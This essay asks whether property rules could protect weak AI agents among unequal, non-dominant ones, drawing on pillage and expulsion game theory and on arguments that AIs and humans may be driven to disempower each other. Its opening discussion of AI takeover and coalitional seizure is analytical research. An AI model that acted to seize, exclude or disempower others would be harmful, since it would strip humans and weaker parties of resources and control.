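# Can a rule of law hold among AI agents of unequal power when none of them dominates?

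## What is the question, and what would count as a rule of law among AI agents?

Under the rule of law, known rules settle what people may do to one another, rather than the wishes of whoever is strongest. Philosophers and political scientists developed the idea for human societies, mostly ones with a government. It has recently come up for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because some writers propose letting such systems own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, argue that under present law humans and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, though the conflict badly harms both. They think rights to make contracts and hold property could make that outcome less likely. Their argument concerns a conflict between two sides. Among many AI agents of unequal strength, there is the further problem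 of what stops several stronger agents from robbing a weaker one.

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, have powers of 50, 40, 30 and 21, where power is a number measuring an agent's capacity to win a fight. A coalition is a set of agents acting together for a time, and its power is the sum of its members' powers. The four agents' total power is 141, and none of them holds half of it, which is 70.5. A cannot defeat the other three together, who have 91. But A and B together have 90, so if they decide to take everything D owns, C and D can oppose them with only 51. Taking another agent's property by force or the threat of force is a seizure, and a coalition with more than half of the total power, such as A and B, is a winning coalition.

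Four agents can split into two camps in seven ways:

| Stronger camp | Power | Weaker camp | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 120 | D | 21 |
| A, B, D | 111 | C | 30 |
| A, C, D | 101 | B | 40 |
| B, C, D | 91 | A | 50 |
| A, B | 90 | C, D | 51 |
| A, C | 80 | B, D | 61 |
| A, D | 71 | B, C | 70 |

A wins with any one partner, even D. The other three can win without A only if they all join together. Here we add up each side's powers and let the bigger total win. This is a simplification, since real fights are uncertain and allies get in each other's way, but it is enough to state the problem.

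### Why a dominant agent changes the question

An agent is a decision-maker with its own goals, so a thousand copies of one model that all work toward the same end count as one agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count agents the same way in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online resource for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also think that separate AIs might fuse, or build a single successor to represent their combined goals. If A and B did that, the result would be one agent with 90 of the total power of 141. That agent would be dominant, meaning that it has more power than all the others combined. The coalition of A and B has the same 90, but its two members must still agree on whom to attack and how to divide the proceeds, and must live with each other afterwards.

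The question of a rule of law among AI agents arises only if no single agent dominates. A dominant agent could take what D owns whether or not the others approved, and would refrain only because of its own goals. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that where only one agent matters, there are no coordination problems for property rules to solve. Whether such an agent will appear is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard call. Assadi puts a 5 to 10 percent chance on runaway improvement of AI software, which is how earlier writers expected one system to get far ahead of all the others.

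The lack of a dominant agent may not be enough to protect D, even though any attacker lives among others who could stop it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, discuss a similar case from history. They report the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that many parties shared power after England's Glorious Revolution, so it was natural to have laws that bound them all, so that no one party would amass too much. Hadfield and Weingast agree that powerful groups can sabotage legal constraints, but deny that political support makes a rule of law easy to establish.

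The four-agent example supports these claims. A can rob D, 50 against 21, if B and C do not intervene. C could prevent this by joining D, 51 against 50, but C would have to find it worth fighting over another agent's property. If A and B attack together, C's help is not enough. D is then safe only if A or B refuses to take part, so whatever protects D has to give at least one of them a reason to refuse.

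### Three kinds of order

If nobody has touched D's property for years, that could be because nobody can win a fight. Two agents of exactly equal power may leave each other alone because neither would gain by attacking. The four agents can't reach that kind of stalemate when they all take sides, because their total power, 141, is an odd number and one camp is always stronger. The winner may still lose more in a fight than it gains, and Fearon warned in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) against assuming that rational parties will fight merely because no authority stops them. But if only the expected losses from fighting prevent attacks, the agent that others can attack with the smallest losses has the least protection, and here that is D.

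D might also be safe because a ruler keeps order. Gowder (2016), in *The logic of commitment*, describes a ruler, borrowed from the economist Mancur Olson, who publishes laws and obeys them because secure subjects produce more for the ruler to extract. Such a state can last for centuries. The ruler constrains lesser officials but is under no constraint, and could drop the law whenever that looked profitable.

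Or each agent leaves D alone because it expects the others to do the same, and to make trouble for it if it does not. Hadfield and Weingast find this kind of legal order in ancient Athens, which had no specialized enforcement agency, in medieval Iceland, among the merchants of medieval Europe, and in gold-rush California before it had a state government. In an earlier paper, *What is Law?* (2012), they built a model in which collective punishment by community members deters wrongdoing without a central enforcer. These cases are good evidence that law can exist without a ruler, but much weaker evidence that such law protects the weak. Gowder points out that Athenian law protected the poorest male citizens, whose arms and numbers the city needed to hold its magistrates to the law, but did not give equal rights to women, slaves or resident foreigners.

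The three differ in what A expects to happen if it tries to seize D's property. In a stalemate, A expects D to defend it successfully. Under a ruler, A expects the ruler to punish it, unless A is the ruler. Where mutual expectation keeps the rules in force, A expects other agents to resist it even though they have lost nothing themselves.

Only that last kind of order counts here as a rule of law, in the minimal sense that known rules protect every member's property, including the weakest member's, and even the strongest expect resistance if they break those rules. This is less than most philosophers ask for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised 2026), the basic demand is that people in authority exercise power within a framework of public norms rather than on their own preferences, and that the law be the same for everyone. There is little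 agreement beyond that, and whether the ideal includes respect for private property is controversial. Gowder's chapter *The Rule of Law: A Basic Account* lists three conditions: preexisting rules reliably constrain officials, subjects can learn the rules and argue about their application, and the rules are general.

Four AI agents without a state have no officials, so the minimal sense of the rule of law keeps the requirements that rules be public, be general and constrain the powerful. It drops courts, hearings and any claim that the division of property is fair, so D may be poor under it. The words "every member" also limit the rules' protection to members, and the membership line is the boundary between agents whose property the rules protect and agents whose property they do not.

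### Equilibria, focal points and promises

An arrangement is self-enforcing if its members keep it without an outside enforcer because keeping it serves each of them. Game theorists formalize this as a Nash equilibrium, a prediction of what every player will do in which no player gains by deviating alone. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives an example in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50. If both are aggressive, each gets 20. If they differ, the friendly one gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. Mutual friendliness is an equilibrium. Mutual aggression is also an equilibrium, because a player who turns friendly alone drops from 20 to 0.

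When a game has several equilibria, players need a way to settle on the same one. A focal point is an outcome that players choose because each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. According to the American Economic Association, many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon.

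Ownership can work this way. In another of Myerson's games, two players each choose whether to claim an asset worth 99 or defer. A lone claimant gets the 99, but if both claim, each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first player claims and the second defers, and in another they do the reverse. Myerson reads these as the two possible states of ownership. In a third equilibrium, each claims with probability 0.99 and gets nothing on average, which he reads as a world without clear property rights. The game has no police, but if both players understand that the asset belongs to the second, the first does better to defer, since it would lose 1 by claiming too.

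But a focal point cannot sustain every rule. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson imagines players in a circle who each write down one name and get paid only if all the names match. If a stranger puts a crown on one player's head, that player becomes the obvious choice. But if each player instead earns 100 dollars every time anyone writes that player's name, everyone writes their own name regardless of who wears the crown.

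The ownership game has the same limit, which matters for unequal agents. Myerson's two claimants are equally strong and both lose from a clash. Suppose instead that A and D play, and that A wins any clash but loses 1 in doing so. A then gets at least 98 by claiming, whatever D does. "D owns it" is no longer an equilibrium, and a shared understanding between A and D cannot restore it. Third parties could, by penalizing A for claiming. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the policing of political officials as a problem of this kind, in which citizens have to coordinate to hold officials to their limits. He finds that differences among citizens make this hard to do unaided.

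Agreements can also run into a commitment problem, which exists when the parties would all prefer a bargain to a fight, but at least one of them would have reason to break the bargain later and cannot bind itself not to. Say D's property includes computing hardware that adds to its owner's power, and A offers to leave D in peace in return for hardware worth 5 points. Before the payment, C and D together could hold off A alone, 51 to 50. Afterward they have 46 and A has 55, so A is better able to take the rest. D can foresee this and may refuse a deal that both would have preferred to a fight. Powell (2006) argues that bargaining over things that affect future power, preventive war and attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage share one basic mechanism.

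### Two opposing answers, and what an answer must do

Optimists argue that AI agents will keep property rules because each of them needs the rules. Assadi thinks each would fear being the next to have its property seized. A comment in Matthew Barnett's collection of short posts, which begins *The fact that AIs will be able to coordinate well*, adds that systems of law and trade emerge fairly robustly among agents of varying power, since working within a legal system usually leaves them better off than war. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that capable AIs could keep such rules among themselves and leave out whoever is too weak to matter. Both sides can accept that a rule of law might arise among AI agents, but they disagree about whom it would cover. A third proposal is for a large group to make a defence pledge, in which members promise in advance to help defend any member whose property is seized,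 whoever the attacker is.

An answer has to hold against coalitions as well as single agents. B, C and D together might deter A alone, since they have 91 against its 50. But the three cannot deter a joint attack by A and B, because B is one of the attackers.

A rule of law also has to protect the weakest member. Gowder describes several cases where law protected those with the power to insist on it while others were oppressed. Those protected included nobles who could constrain their king, and whites in the United States before the abolition of slavery and, to a lesser degree, after it. He expects law that serves a broader group to last longer, other things equal, because a broader group can resist in more circumstances. But he says explicitly that the rule of law helps people defend power they already have and does not create it from nothing. D at least has a power of 21 to use in a fight.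 A member with a power of 1 would be harder to protect, and a scheme that protects only members whose help somebody needs in effect excludes that agent from membership.

Finally, the arrangement has to survive changes in relative power, which Gowder calls power-shifting shocks. In his example, nobles hold a king to the law because he depends on their soldiers, until the monarchy learns to centralize military force and the nobles can no longer resist alone. Either they recruit the middle class and the law becomes more general, or a dictatorship follows. Among AI agents, a much smaller shift could matter. If D's power falls from 21 to 19, the total becomes 139 and half is 69.5, so B and C, with 70, become a winning coalition, and A and D, with 69, stop being one. Any two of A, B and C can then win without D, and adding D to a losing coalition never makes it win. If A had been sparing D as a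 possible ally, it would no longer have that reason to do so.

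## Which divisions of wealth survive when any stronger coalition can seize from a weaker one?

If D pays A in computing hardware, the payment makes A stronger. Seizure can also strengthen an attacker, since what it takes may help it win the next fight. The economist James Jordan built a family of games around this possibility. In *Pillage and property* (2006), he calls them pillage games and presents them as a model of Hobbesian anarchy, in which no government secures anyone's property.

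### How a pillage game works

A fixed amount of wealth, which we can set at 1, lies divided among a finite number of players. Nobody produces anything, so one player's gain is always another's loss. A power function gives each coalition a number that depends on its members and their wealth. It has to meet three conditions:

- Adding a member never makes a coalition weaker.
- If no member of a coalition gets poorer, the coalition doesn't get weaker.
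- If every member of a coalition gets richer, the coalition gets strictly stronger.

Rowat and Kerber's *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (2014) points out that a coalition's power therefore cannot depend on what outsiders own. In the simplest of Jordan's power functions, "wealth is power", a coalition's power is the sum of its members' wealth.

If the current division of wealth were replaced by another, some players would gain, some would lose, and the rest would have the same as before. The new division overturns the old if the gainers have strictly more power than the losers under the current division. Seizure costs nothing and never fails, so the gainers can then impose the new division. Players whose wealth stays the same are bystanders, and their power doesn't count for either side.

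Because bystanders don't count, a coalition can seize property without being a winning coalition among all the players. A player with 0.3 of the wealth can rob one with 0.2 if the player with the other 0.5 is unaffected.

### The core and the stable set

The core is the set of divisions that no other division overturns. When wealth is power, it contains only the divisions in which one player owns everything and those in which two players own half each. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung 2008) gives a short proof. If some player owns more than nothing but less than half, all the others together can rob it. If some player owns more than half but not everything, it can rob all the others, so the only shares possible in the core are 0, 1/2 and 1.

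The core may be too strict a test. It can exclude a division because some coalition could profit from a seizure, even if that seizure would lead to another in which a member of the coalition lost out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a different test for whole sets of divisions. A set is stable if no division in it overturns another, and each division outside it is overturned by at least one inside. Every stable set includes all the divisions in the core, but it can also include divisions that some division outside the set overturns.

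Three players, X, Y and Z, hold 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the wealth. X can rob Y if Z stands by, and the shares become 3/4, 0 and 1/4. X can then rob Z too. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, use this case to explain Jordan's account of foresight, in which Z shouldn't remain neutral during the first robbery if it anticipates the second. If Z sides with Y, their combined 1/2 matches X's share, so X cannot rob either.

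Suppose instead that X has 0.4, Y has 0.35 and Z has 0.25. X can take 0.10 from Y, which leaves the shares at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Z has no reason to interfere, because X is now evenly matched with the other two combined and Z's property is as safe as it can be. If X tried to take all of Y's 0.35, Z would expect to be robbed next and would join Y, giving them 0.6 against X's 0.4. Z's foresight limits how much X can take from Y, but X can still take some.

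X's small robbery is one of four outcomes in the stable set. In each of the other three, two players rob the third of everything and end up with half each. Any pair is strong enough to do this, since X and Y would have 0.75 against Z's 0.25, X and Z would have 0.65 against Y's 0.35, and Y and Z would have 0.6 against the 0.4 of X, the richest player. The theory doesn't predict which of the four outcomes will happen.

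### The theorem on halves and powers of two

Jordan proved that when wealth is power, the only stable set is the set of all dyadic divisions. A division is dyadic if each player's share is either 0 or a term in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An equal division among four players is therefore in this set. An equal division among three is not, because any two of them can rob the third and have half each.

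The theorem is easy to confuse with the result in *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003), which concerns a game where a coalition needs more than half of all the wealth to seize anything. The unique stable set in that game consists of the divisions in which one player has half the wealth, along with the equal divisions among a number of players that is a power of two. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are therefore stable there but not in the pillage game, where the second player can rob the third if the first does not intervene.

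Dutta and Vohra object to how Jordan introduces foresight. They argue that X's power to rob Y cannot depend on what people expect to happen afterward. They keep the original rule, under which Z stays out of a robbery that doesn't affect Z's wealth, and let the players look ahead. The core is then the only set that passes the farsighted version of the stability test, so the division into 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 no longer survives.

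Jordan's treatment seems right for a robbery that Z can see coming and reach in time, and Dutta and Vohra's for one that is over before Z can act. Dutta and Vohra also consider players who expect each coalition to make the best move open to it. Among four such players, an equal division survives along with the core, because the members of any coalition that robbed one of the four would expect one of their own to be robbed later.

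### The four agents when wealth is power

Suppose the powers of A, B, C and D, 50, 40, 30 and 21, are simply the amounts they own. None of these is a half, a quarter or an eighth of 141, so the division isn't stable. There are 35 dyadic divisions among four players, and nine of them overturn this one:

| Gainers | Power | Losers | Power | New shares of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 90 | C, D | 51 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |
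| A, C | 80 | B, D | 61 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |
| A, C | 80 | B, D | 61 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
| A, C | 80 | B, D | 61 | 1/2, 1/8, 1/4, 1/8 |
| A, D | 71 | B, C | 70 | 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 |
| A, D | 71 | B, C | 70 | 1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4 |
| A, D | 71 | B, C | 70 | 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 |
| A, C, D | 101 | B | 40 | 1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4 |
| B, C, D | 91 | A | 50 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

D loses everything in three of the nine and gains in five, while B, the second strongest, gains in only two. The weakest agent therefore isn't always the most likely victim, since A may gain more by allying with D than by seizing its wealth, though these counts aren't probabilities. Still, at least one agent ends up with nothing in seven of the nine.

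### How much protection a stable division gives

Stability in this sense is a balance of power and has little to do with fairness or prior ownership. Kerber and Rowat (2011), in *A Ramsey Bound on Stable Sets in Jordan Pillage Games*, note that when wealth is power, the stable set for three players contains nine divisions, only three of which leave every player with something. With four players, 13 of the 35 divisions do. Rowat and Kerber also prove that in any pillage game where players differ only in wealth, a non-empty core contains every division in which one player owns everything.

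The protection is also fragile. Jordan showed that a stable set in any pillage game contains only finitely many divisions, so a randomly chosen division is almost certainly not in it. If X, Y and Z hold 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and Y earns a little, the shares might become 0.49, 0.26 and 0.25. X can then take the extra 0.01 from Y, and Z still has no reason to object. If X earns instead, and the shares become 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, X can rob both of the others.

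A rule of law in the minimal sense would protect Y's wealth, whatever the amount, and let Y keep what it earns. But in Jordan's game, Y is safe only while its wealth is the right size relative to everyone else's.

### When numbers or fixed strengths matter

Power may depend more on numbers than on wealth. Jordan and Obadia (2015), in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, studied pillage games in which the larger of two opposing coalitions always wins and wealth only breaks ties. With two or three players, the stable set is unique. For three, it consists of the divisions in which two players have half each and the third has nothing. For more players, they looked for symmetric stable sets, which stay the same if the players swap places. There is exactly one for any odd number of players, but none for an even number of four or more.

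Agents may also have strengths that nobody can take from them. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, define an agent's power as its wealth plus a fixed intrinsic strength. They find that with three agents there is at most one stable set, and very often none.

Suppose only A, B and C remain, with intrinsic strengths of 50, 40 and 30, and each unit of wealth adds one unit of power. By the conditions that Kerber and colleagues derive, these three have no stable set, however much wealth there is to divide. If the total wealth is 100 and A owns 60, A's power is 110. B and C share the other 40, so their combined power is also 110, which is just enough to hold A off.

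But if B has more than 15 of the 40, B is stronger than C and can take more from C. The only divisions that could overturn this one and belong to a stable set give B a still larger part of the 40, and the series ends with B owning all of it. C then has nothing to lose, so it no longer counts among the losers when A attacks, and A has to beat only B, which it does by 110 to 80. A stable set would have to include this last division but cannot, because the division in which A owns everything is in the core and overturns it.

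This concept of stability makes no prediction about A, B and C, so it doesn't prove that they would rob one another forever. Kerber and colleagues suggest that other ways of combining strength and wealth might do better. In their three-agent model, stable divisions that leave everyone with something appear only in special cases. In one of these, exactly one agent has any intrinsic strength, and that strength is at least a third of the total wealth but less than all of it. If it is half the total, that agent owns 0.25 of the wealth and the others own 0.375 each. If it exceeds the total, the only stable division gives that agent everything.

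Some games have more than one stable set. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) constructs a game with one strong agent and three weak ones. At almost every division, the strong agent can take everything the others have. At four special divisions, the weak agents' combined strength rises to match the strong agent's exactly. Agents can overturn each of these four divisions in favor of the next, and the last in favor of the first, so a stable set can include either pair of opposite divisions but not both pairs.

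MacKenzie and colleagues construct games for n agents with up to 2^((n−1)/3) stable sets, or 1,024 for 31 agents. In such games, the agents' powers don't determine which divisions last. A shared expectation would have to determine that, much as a focal point does. The construction is artificial, though, because the weak agents' extra strength appears only at a few exact divisions.

### When wealth has to be produced

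The original pillage game leaves out the production that can be lost when an asset is seized from those who use it best. Jordan (2009), in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, considers land that would yield more if others owned it. Redistributing the land could benefit everyone if the old owners were compensated, but by giving it up they might also lose the power to insist on payment, so they block the change. Jordan finds that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient allocation. A broader solution, called the legitimate set, can support them all for a large class of power functions.

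Expectations can have a stronger effect in Chaturvedi's (2021) *Stability and efficiency in a model of production and pillage*, which models a society with one indivisible productive asset and no legal means of enforcing ownership. A coalition can produce wealth with the asset or seize it from a weaker coalition. Chaturvedi shows that, in a wide class of cases, expectations alone can keep some efficient arrangements in place.

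In one of his proofs, all the players own the asset jointly, and each adds a fixed and fairly large amount of power to any coalition it joins. If some players seize the asset, the others can take it back with the help of all but one of the robbers. Everyone can then return to joint ownership on terms that leave the excluded robber with less than it had at the start. A player who fears being that robber will not join the seizure.

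The result assumes that robbers are farsighted and cautious. Chaturvedi uses the consistent set, a solution that the game theorist Chwe proposed in 1994, in which a seizure is deterred if it could lead to an outcome that leaves one of the robbers no better off. Dutta and Vohra criticize this solution with an example in which one player holds back for fear of a response that the other player would have no reason to choose. So Chaturvedi's model shows that fear of retaliation can protect property without courts or police, but it gives less reason to think that anyone would actually retaliate, and a bolder robber might take the risk.

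### Is seizure ever free and certain?

All these results assume that the stronger side always wins and loses nothing in doing so. Rowat and Kerber defend this assumption with cases in which the weaker side gives in because everyone knows who would win. For example, merchant ships surrender to pirates, and people who oppose a new government still pay their taxes. Kerber and colleagues add that the losers of democratic elections concede in public, which discourages their supporters from starting a civil war they would lose.

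These examples are reasonable for lopsided contests but less helpful when the two sides are nearly equal, and many of the model's predictions come from nearly equal contests. In the table, A and D can rob B and C because they have 71 against 70. It's hard to believe that B and C would hand over their property because of a difference of one.

Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power involved, and the winner takes everything both sides own. A and D then win 141 with probability 71/141, which is worth 71 on average, the same as they already have. The same holds for any two sides when wealth is power, so nobody gains on average by attacking. If fighting destroys even a little wealth, attackers lose on average.

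But this depends on the attacker risking everything. If A attacks D alone and risks only 21, the same amount it could win, its average gain is about 8.6. Uncertainty by itself wouldn't protect D then, and the fighting would also have to cost A more than 8.6.

Other economists have studied costly and uncertain conflict directly. Jung reports a result by Skaperdas (1992) that cooperation is possible in equilibrium if the chance of winning doesn't respond too sharply to what each individual does. However, Jung notes that this line of work limits coalitions or leaves them out, so it says little about a joint attack by A and B. (The jungle, a related model of coercion, also has a version with costly seizure, which bears on who can enforce rules.)

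Jung himself drops a different assumption, that allies can combine their power wherever they are. In his version of the wealth-is-power game, players live in regions and must meet in the same region to fight together. Seizure is still free. With three players, the stable set includes divisions in which one player owns more than half but not all of the wealth, and the other two have equal shares and live in different regions. With four players and two regions, no stable set exists. But if the players can foresee what will happen, Jung finds that the stable divisions are the same with or without the restriction, because players who expect to be robbed can gather in one region beforehand.

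## Do coalitions formed to seize from others then turn on their own members?

A and B can take everything C and D own, 90 against 51. But that would leave only A and B, and A could then take everything B owns, 50 against 40. If B sees this coming, it may refuse to join A, and C and D would then keep their property.

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models this kind of mistrust in ruling groups, such as juntas and committees, where whoever has the most power at the moment decides how to share the spoils.

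### A game of expulsion

Each agent has a fixed amount of power and wants a share of a fixed resource. A coalition with more than half of the group's power can expel everyone else. Those it expels get nothing and can never return. The survivors continue under the same rule until nobody wants to expel anyone, then divide the resource in proportion to their power. In Jordan's pillage games, a robber could take a little and leave the victim in the game. Permanent expulsion gives agents more reason to be wary of their partners.

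Promises aren't binding, so an agent with a power of 10 can't credibly offer half of the resource to a partner with a power of 1. To support the claim that coalition members divide the resource in proportion to their power, Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that parties in coalition governments receive cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their seats. That evidence comes from countries with working constitutions, so it only weakly supports a claim about agents who divide things by force.

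A coalition is self-enforcing in this model if it contains no smaller coalition that is both self-enforcing and winning within it. The definition isn't circular, because one can apply it to coalitions in order of size. A single agent is always self-enforcing, and from that one can work out which pairs are self-enforcing, then which trios, and so on.

### Why pairs fail and trios can hold

When two agents of unequal power form a coalition, the stronger has more than half of their total power and can expel the weaker, so no unequal pair is self-enforcing.

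If we leave A out for the moment, the coalition of B, C and D, with powers of 40, 30 and 21, is stable. No member can act alone, since even B has less power than C and D together. Any two members could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker won't help. C and D could expel B, 51 to 40, but C would then expel D. B and D could expel C, 61 to 30, but B would then expel D. B and C could expel D, 70 to 21, but B would then expel C.

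D is safe in this trio without having a single friend. C leaves D alone only because C fears B.

### Why the strongest of the four loses everything

When A is present too, the group of four does not hold together. Each trio outweighs the agent it leaves out, and each is self-enforcing, because its strongest member has less power than the other two combined:

| Coalition | Power | Strongest member against the rest | Percentage shares of A, B, C, D |
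|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 141 | 50 against 91 | 35.5, 28.4, 21.3, 14.9 |
| A, B, C | 120 | 50 against 70 | 41.7, 33.3, 25.0, 0 |
| A, B, D | 111 | 50 against 61 | 45.0, 36.0, 0, 18.9 |
| A, C, D | 101 | 50 against 51 | 49.5, 0, 29.7, 20.8 |
| B, C, D | 91 | 40 against 51 | 0, 44.0, 33.0, 23.1 |

Any of these trios could expel the fourth agent and then stay together. A could also win with any one partner, but no partner would agree because A would expel it next.

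Any two winning coalitions share at least one member, since each has more than half of the power. To choose among the trios, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the shared members pick the coalition that gives them the larger share, which is always the one with less total power. The weakest coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing therefore prevails. Here that is B, C and D, whose combined power is 91. Each of them gets its largest share in that trio, and A, the strongest agent, loses everything.

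Acemoglu and colleagues also derive this outcome from a voting game. A randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition, and its members vote on it. If those in favor have more than half of the group's power, the coalition expels everyone else, and the survivors start again. Each expulsion carries a tiny penalty for the survivors. In the equilibrium they select, the final coalition forms after at most one round. Any agent who would be expelled later votes against the first expulsion, which prevents a series of betrayals.

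The voting game has another equilibrium in which everyone votes against every proposal and nobody loses anything. No agent can gain by changing only its own vote, since that wouldn't alter the result. Acemoglu and colleagues reject this equilibrium as unreasonable, because three of the agents have enough votes to expel the fourth and would gain by it. It is still the interesting equilibrium for a rule of law, because it protects everyone's property, but it is fragile. An agent who votes for an expulsion that fails suffers no penalty, so B, C and D might as well try.

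### Group size and changes in power

Acemoglu and colleagues show that when agents are so nearly equal that a larger coalition always has more power than a smaller one, a group is self-enforcing only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). In a group of four, five or six, the three strongest members have more than half the power and can hold together as a trio, so they can expel the rest. A group of seven stays together because no trio has half the power, and any four, five or six members who took over would soon split.

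The four-agent example narrowly meets the condition. A's 50 is less than the weakest pair's 51, and the strongest pair's 90 is less than the weakest trio's 91. By the same reasoning, a hundred nearly equal agents would shrink to a group of 63, and the 37 strongest would lose everything.

A stable group is also hard to enlarge. If a new agent, E, joins B, C and D, either those three outweigh E and can expel it, or E outweighs them and can expel all three. Protecting more agents by admitting them one at a time therefore doesn't work in this model. Merging two stable groups creates the same problem, because one outweighs the other. Losing a member can also break up a stable group, since B would expel C if D disappeared.

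Changes in power have less regular effects. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, except when there are exact ties, sufficiently small changes do not affect the outcome. In the four-agent example, B, C and D still prevail if D's power falls from 21 to 11. But if it falls to 9, B's power of 40 exceeds C and D's combined 39, so B would expel both once A was gone. The only trio that can then hold together is A, B and C, and they expel D.

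A gains nothing from extra power until its total exceeds 91, because the other three expel it at any power between 40 and 91. Above 91, A is dominant and expels them. If A could cut its own power to 39, B would become the strongest agent, and A, C and D would expel B instead. Acemoglu and colleagues note that individuals might give up their guns to make themselves acceptable as partners.

Whether the weakest agent survives depends on the exact powers of the others. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example in which four agents have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, and all of them are safe. The agent with 20 would dominate any smaller group it belonged to, so nobody will join it in an expulsion. The other three could expel it, 21 to 20, but the agent with 11 would then expel its two partners. The agent with 3 matters because without it, the agent with 20 would outweigh the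 other two combined.

The weak agent can lose that protection even if its own power stays the same. Acemoglu and colleagues describe five agents with powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. The agents with 2, 20 and 21 win, since neither strong agent can outweigh the other plus the weak one. If the strongest agent's power rises from 21 to 40, the agents with 10, 15 and 20 win instead, and the agent with 2 loses everything.

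An agent too weak to change which coalition wins gets no protection. If an agent with a power of 2 joined A, B, C and D, the trio of B, C and D would still win and expel it along with A.

### When the weaker side can win

In the expulsion game, a side with power 51 always beats a side with power 50. Polborn and Polborn study three agents whose fights have uncertain outcomes. Attackers with combined power a beat defenders with combined power d with probability aᵏ/(aᵏ + dᵏ). If k is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power. As k grows, the stronger side wins more reliably, and for very large k the outcome is almost as certain as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Losers are out of the game, and the winners can then fight each other. If k is more than 1, the stronger of two unequal survivors always attacks the weaker.

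Agents in this model join coalitions they expect to break up. Suppose three agents are equally strong and k is 2. If two of them attack the third, their power is 2 against 1 and they have an 80 percent chance of winning. If they win, they then fight each other at even odds, so each has a 40 percent chance overall of ending up with everything. Under peace, each would have a third. Both therefore gain on average by attacking, though each knows its partner may destroy it.

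A group of three can also break down when no two of them would agree to attack, because one member can attack alone. With k at 3, this happens in the group of B, C and D, where C can attack B alone. The weaker partner would refuse any joint attack because its chance of ending up with everything would be lower than its share of the resource at peace, which is 33 percent for C and 23 percent for D.

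D must then decide whether to join C. If it does, they have a 67 percent chance of beating B, and D then has a 26 percent chance of beating C, so D's overall chance of ending up with everything is about 17 percent. If D stays out, it has to fight the winner, probably B, and its chance is about 16 percent. So D joins, although it would have preferred peace. C's chance of ending up with everything is then about 50 percent, well above its 33 percent share at peace.

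In the expulsion game, B, C and D were stable because D could keep the peace by refusing to join a plot. That doesn't work in this example, because D can refuse only after C has started the fight. Polborn and Polborn prove that the same thing happens with any three unequal agents, none of them dominant, if k is large enough. The agent of middle strength attacks the strongest, and the weakest joins in. Stable trios are rare in their model, and require substantial differences in power and a k that is neither too low nor too high.

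Polborn and Polborn compare this to the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Stalin against Trotsky. Stalin then broke with them and, with the support of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, expelled them from the party's leadership. He expelled those three from the politburo in 1929 and 1930. The sequence fits the model, but Zinoviev and Kamenev may have misjudged Stalin, so it isn't good evidence that people join coalitions while expecting betrayal.

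### When seizure makes the winners stronger

Both models keep each agent's power fixed, even after a seizure. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, studied a version in which the winning coalition divides a prize every round and each member's share adds to its power. In his example, four agents have powers of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10, and the prize is 3.

If the winners divide the prize in proportion to power and losers are permanently excluded, the winners' relative strengths never change. Only the coalition of all four agents is then stable, because in any coalition of three, one member outweighs the other two combined. That member is the agent with power 10 if it belongs to the coalition, and otherwise the agent with power 8.

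If the three strongest agents expel the weakest and take 1 each, their powers become 2.5, 9 and 11. The strongest now has less than the other two combined, so the three can hold together. Equal shares protect the agent that started with 1.5 from its stronger partners, but the weakest agent loses everything.

Jandoc also considers the case where losers get none of the prize but keep their power. If the winners divide the prize equally, the two strongest agents can share it forever. After the first round, they have power of 9.5 and 11.5. The agent with 11.5 can't turn on its partner, because the partner and the two excluded agents together have 12. The weak agents therefore protect one strong agent from the other but get none of the prize. If the winners instead divide the prize in proportion to power, the two weak agents keep switching between the strong ones to get a larger share, and only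 a coalition of all four avoids this.

### A veto for every member

A voting rule might protect those whom a balance of power leaves exposed. Li, Roland and Xie (2022), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, model a council with a king and at least two ordinary members who own property. In each period, any member can fight for the throne. Everyone who fights loses their property, and the losers leave the council with nothing. The king can then propose to seize the property of some number of randomly chosen members. The ordinary members vote, and a fixed number of votes against the proposal blocks it.

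Members who aren't on the list lose nothing, and Li and colleagues assume they vote for the seizure. The king can therefore always list one member fewer than the number of votes needed to block it. In a council of five where three votes block a seizure, the king lists two of the four ordinary members in every period, and those two lose everything. A member who stays out of the fight for the throne is no safer. If seized property is valuable enough, every member fights for the throne in every period.

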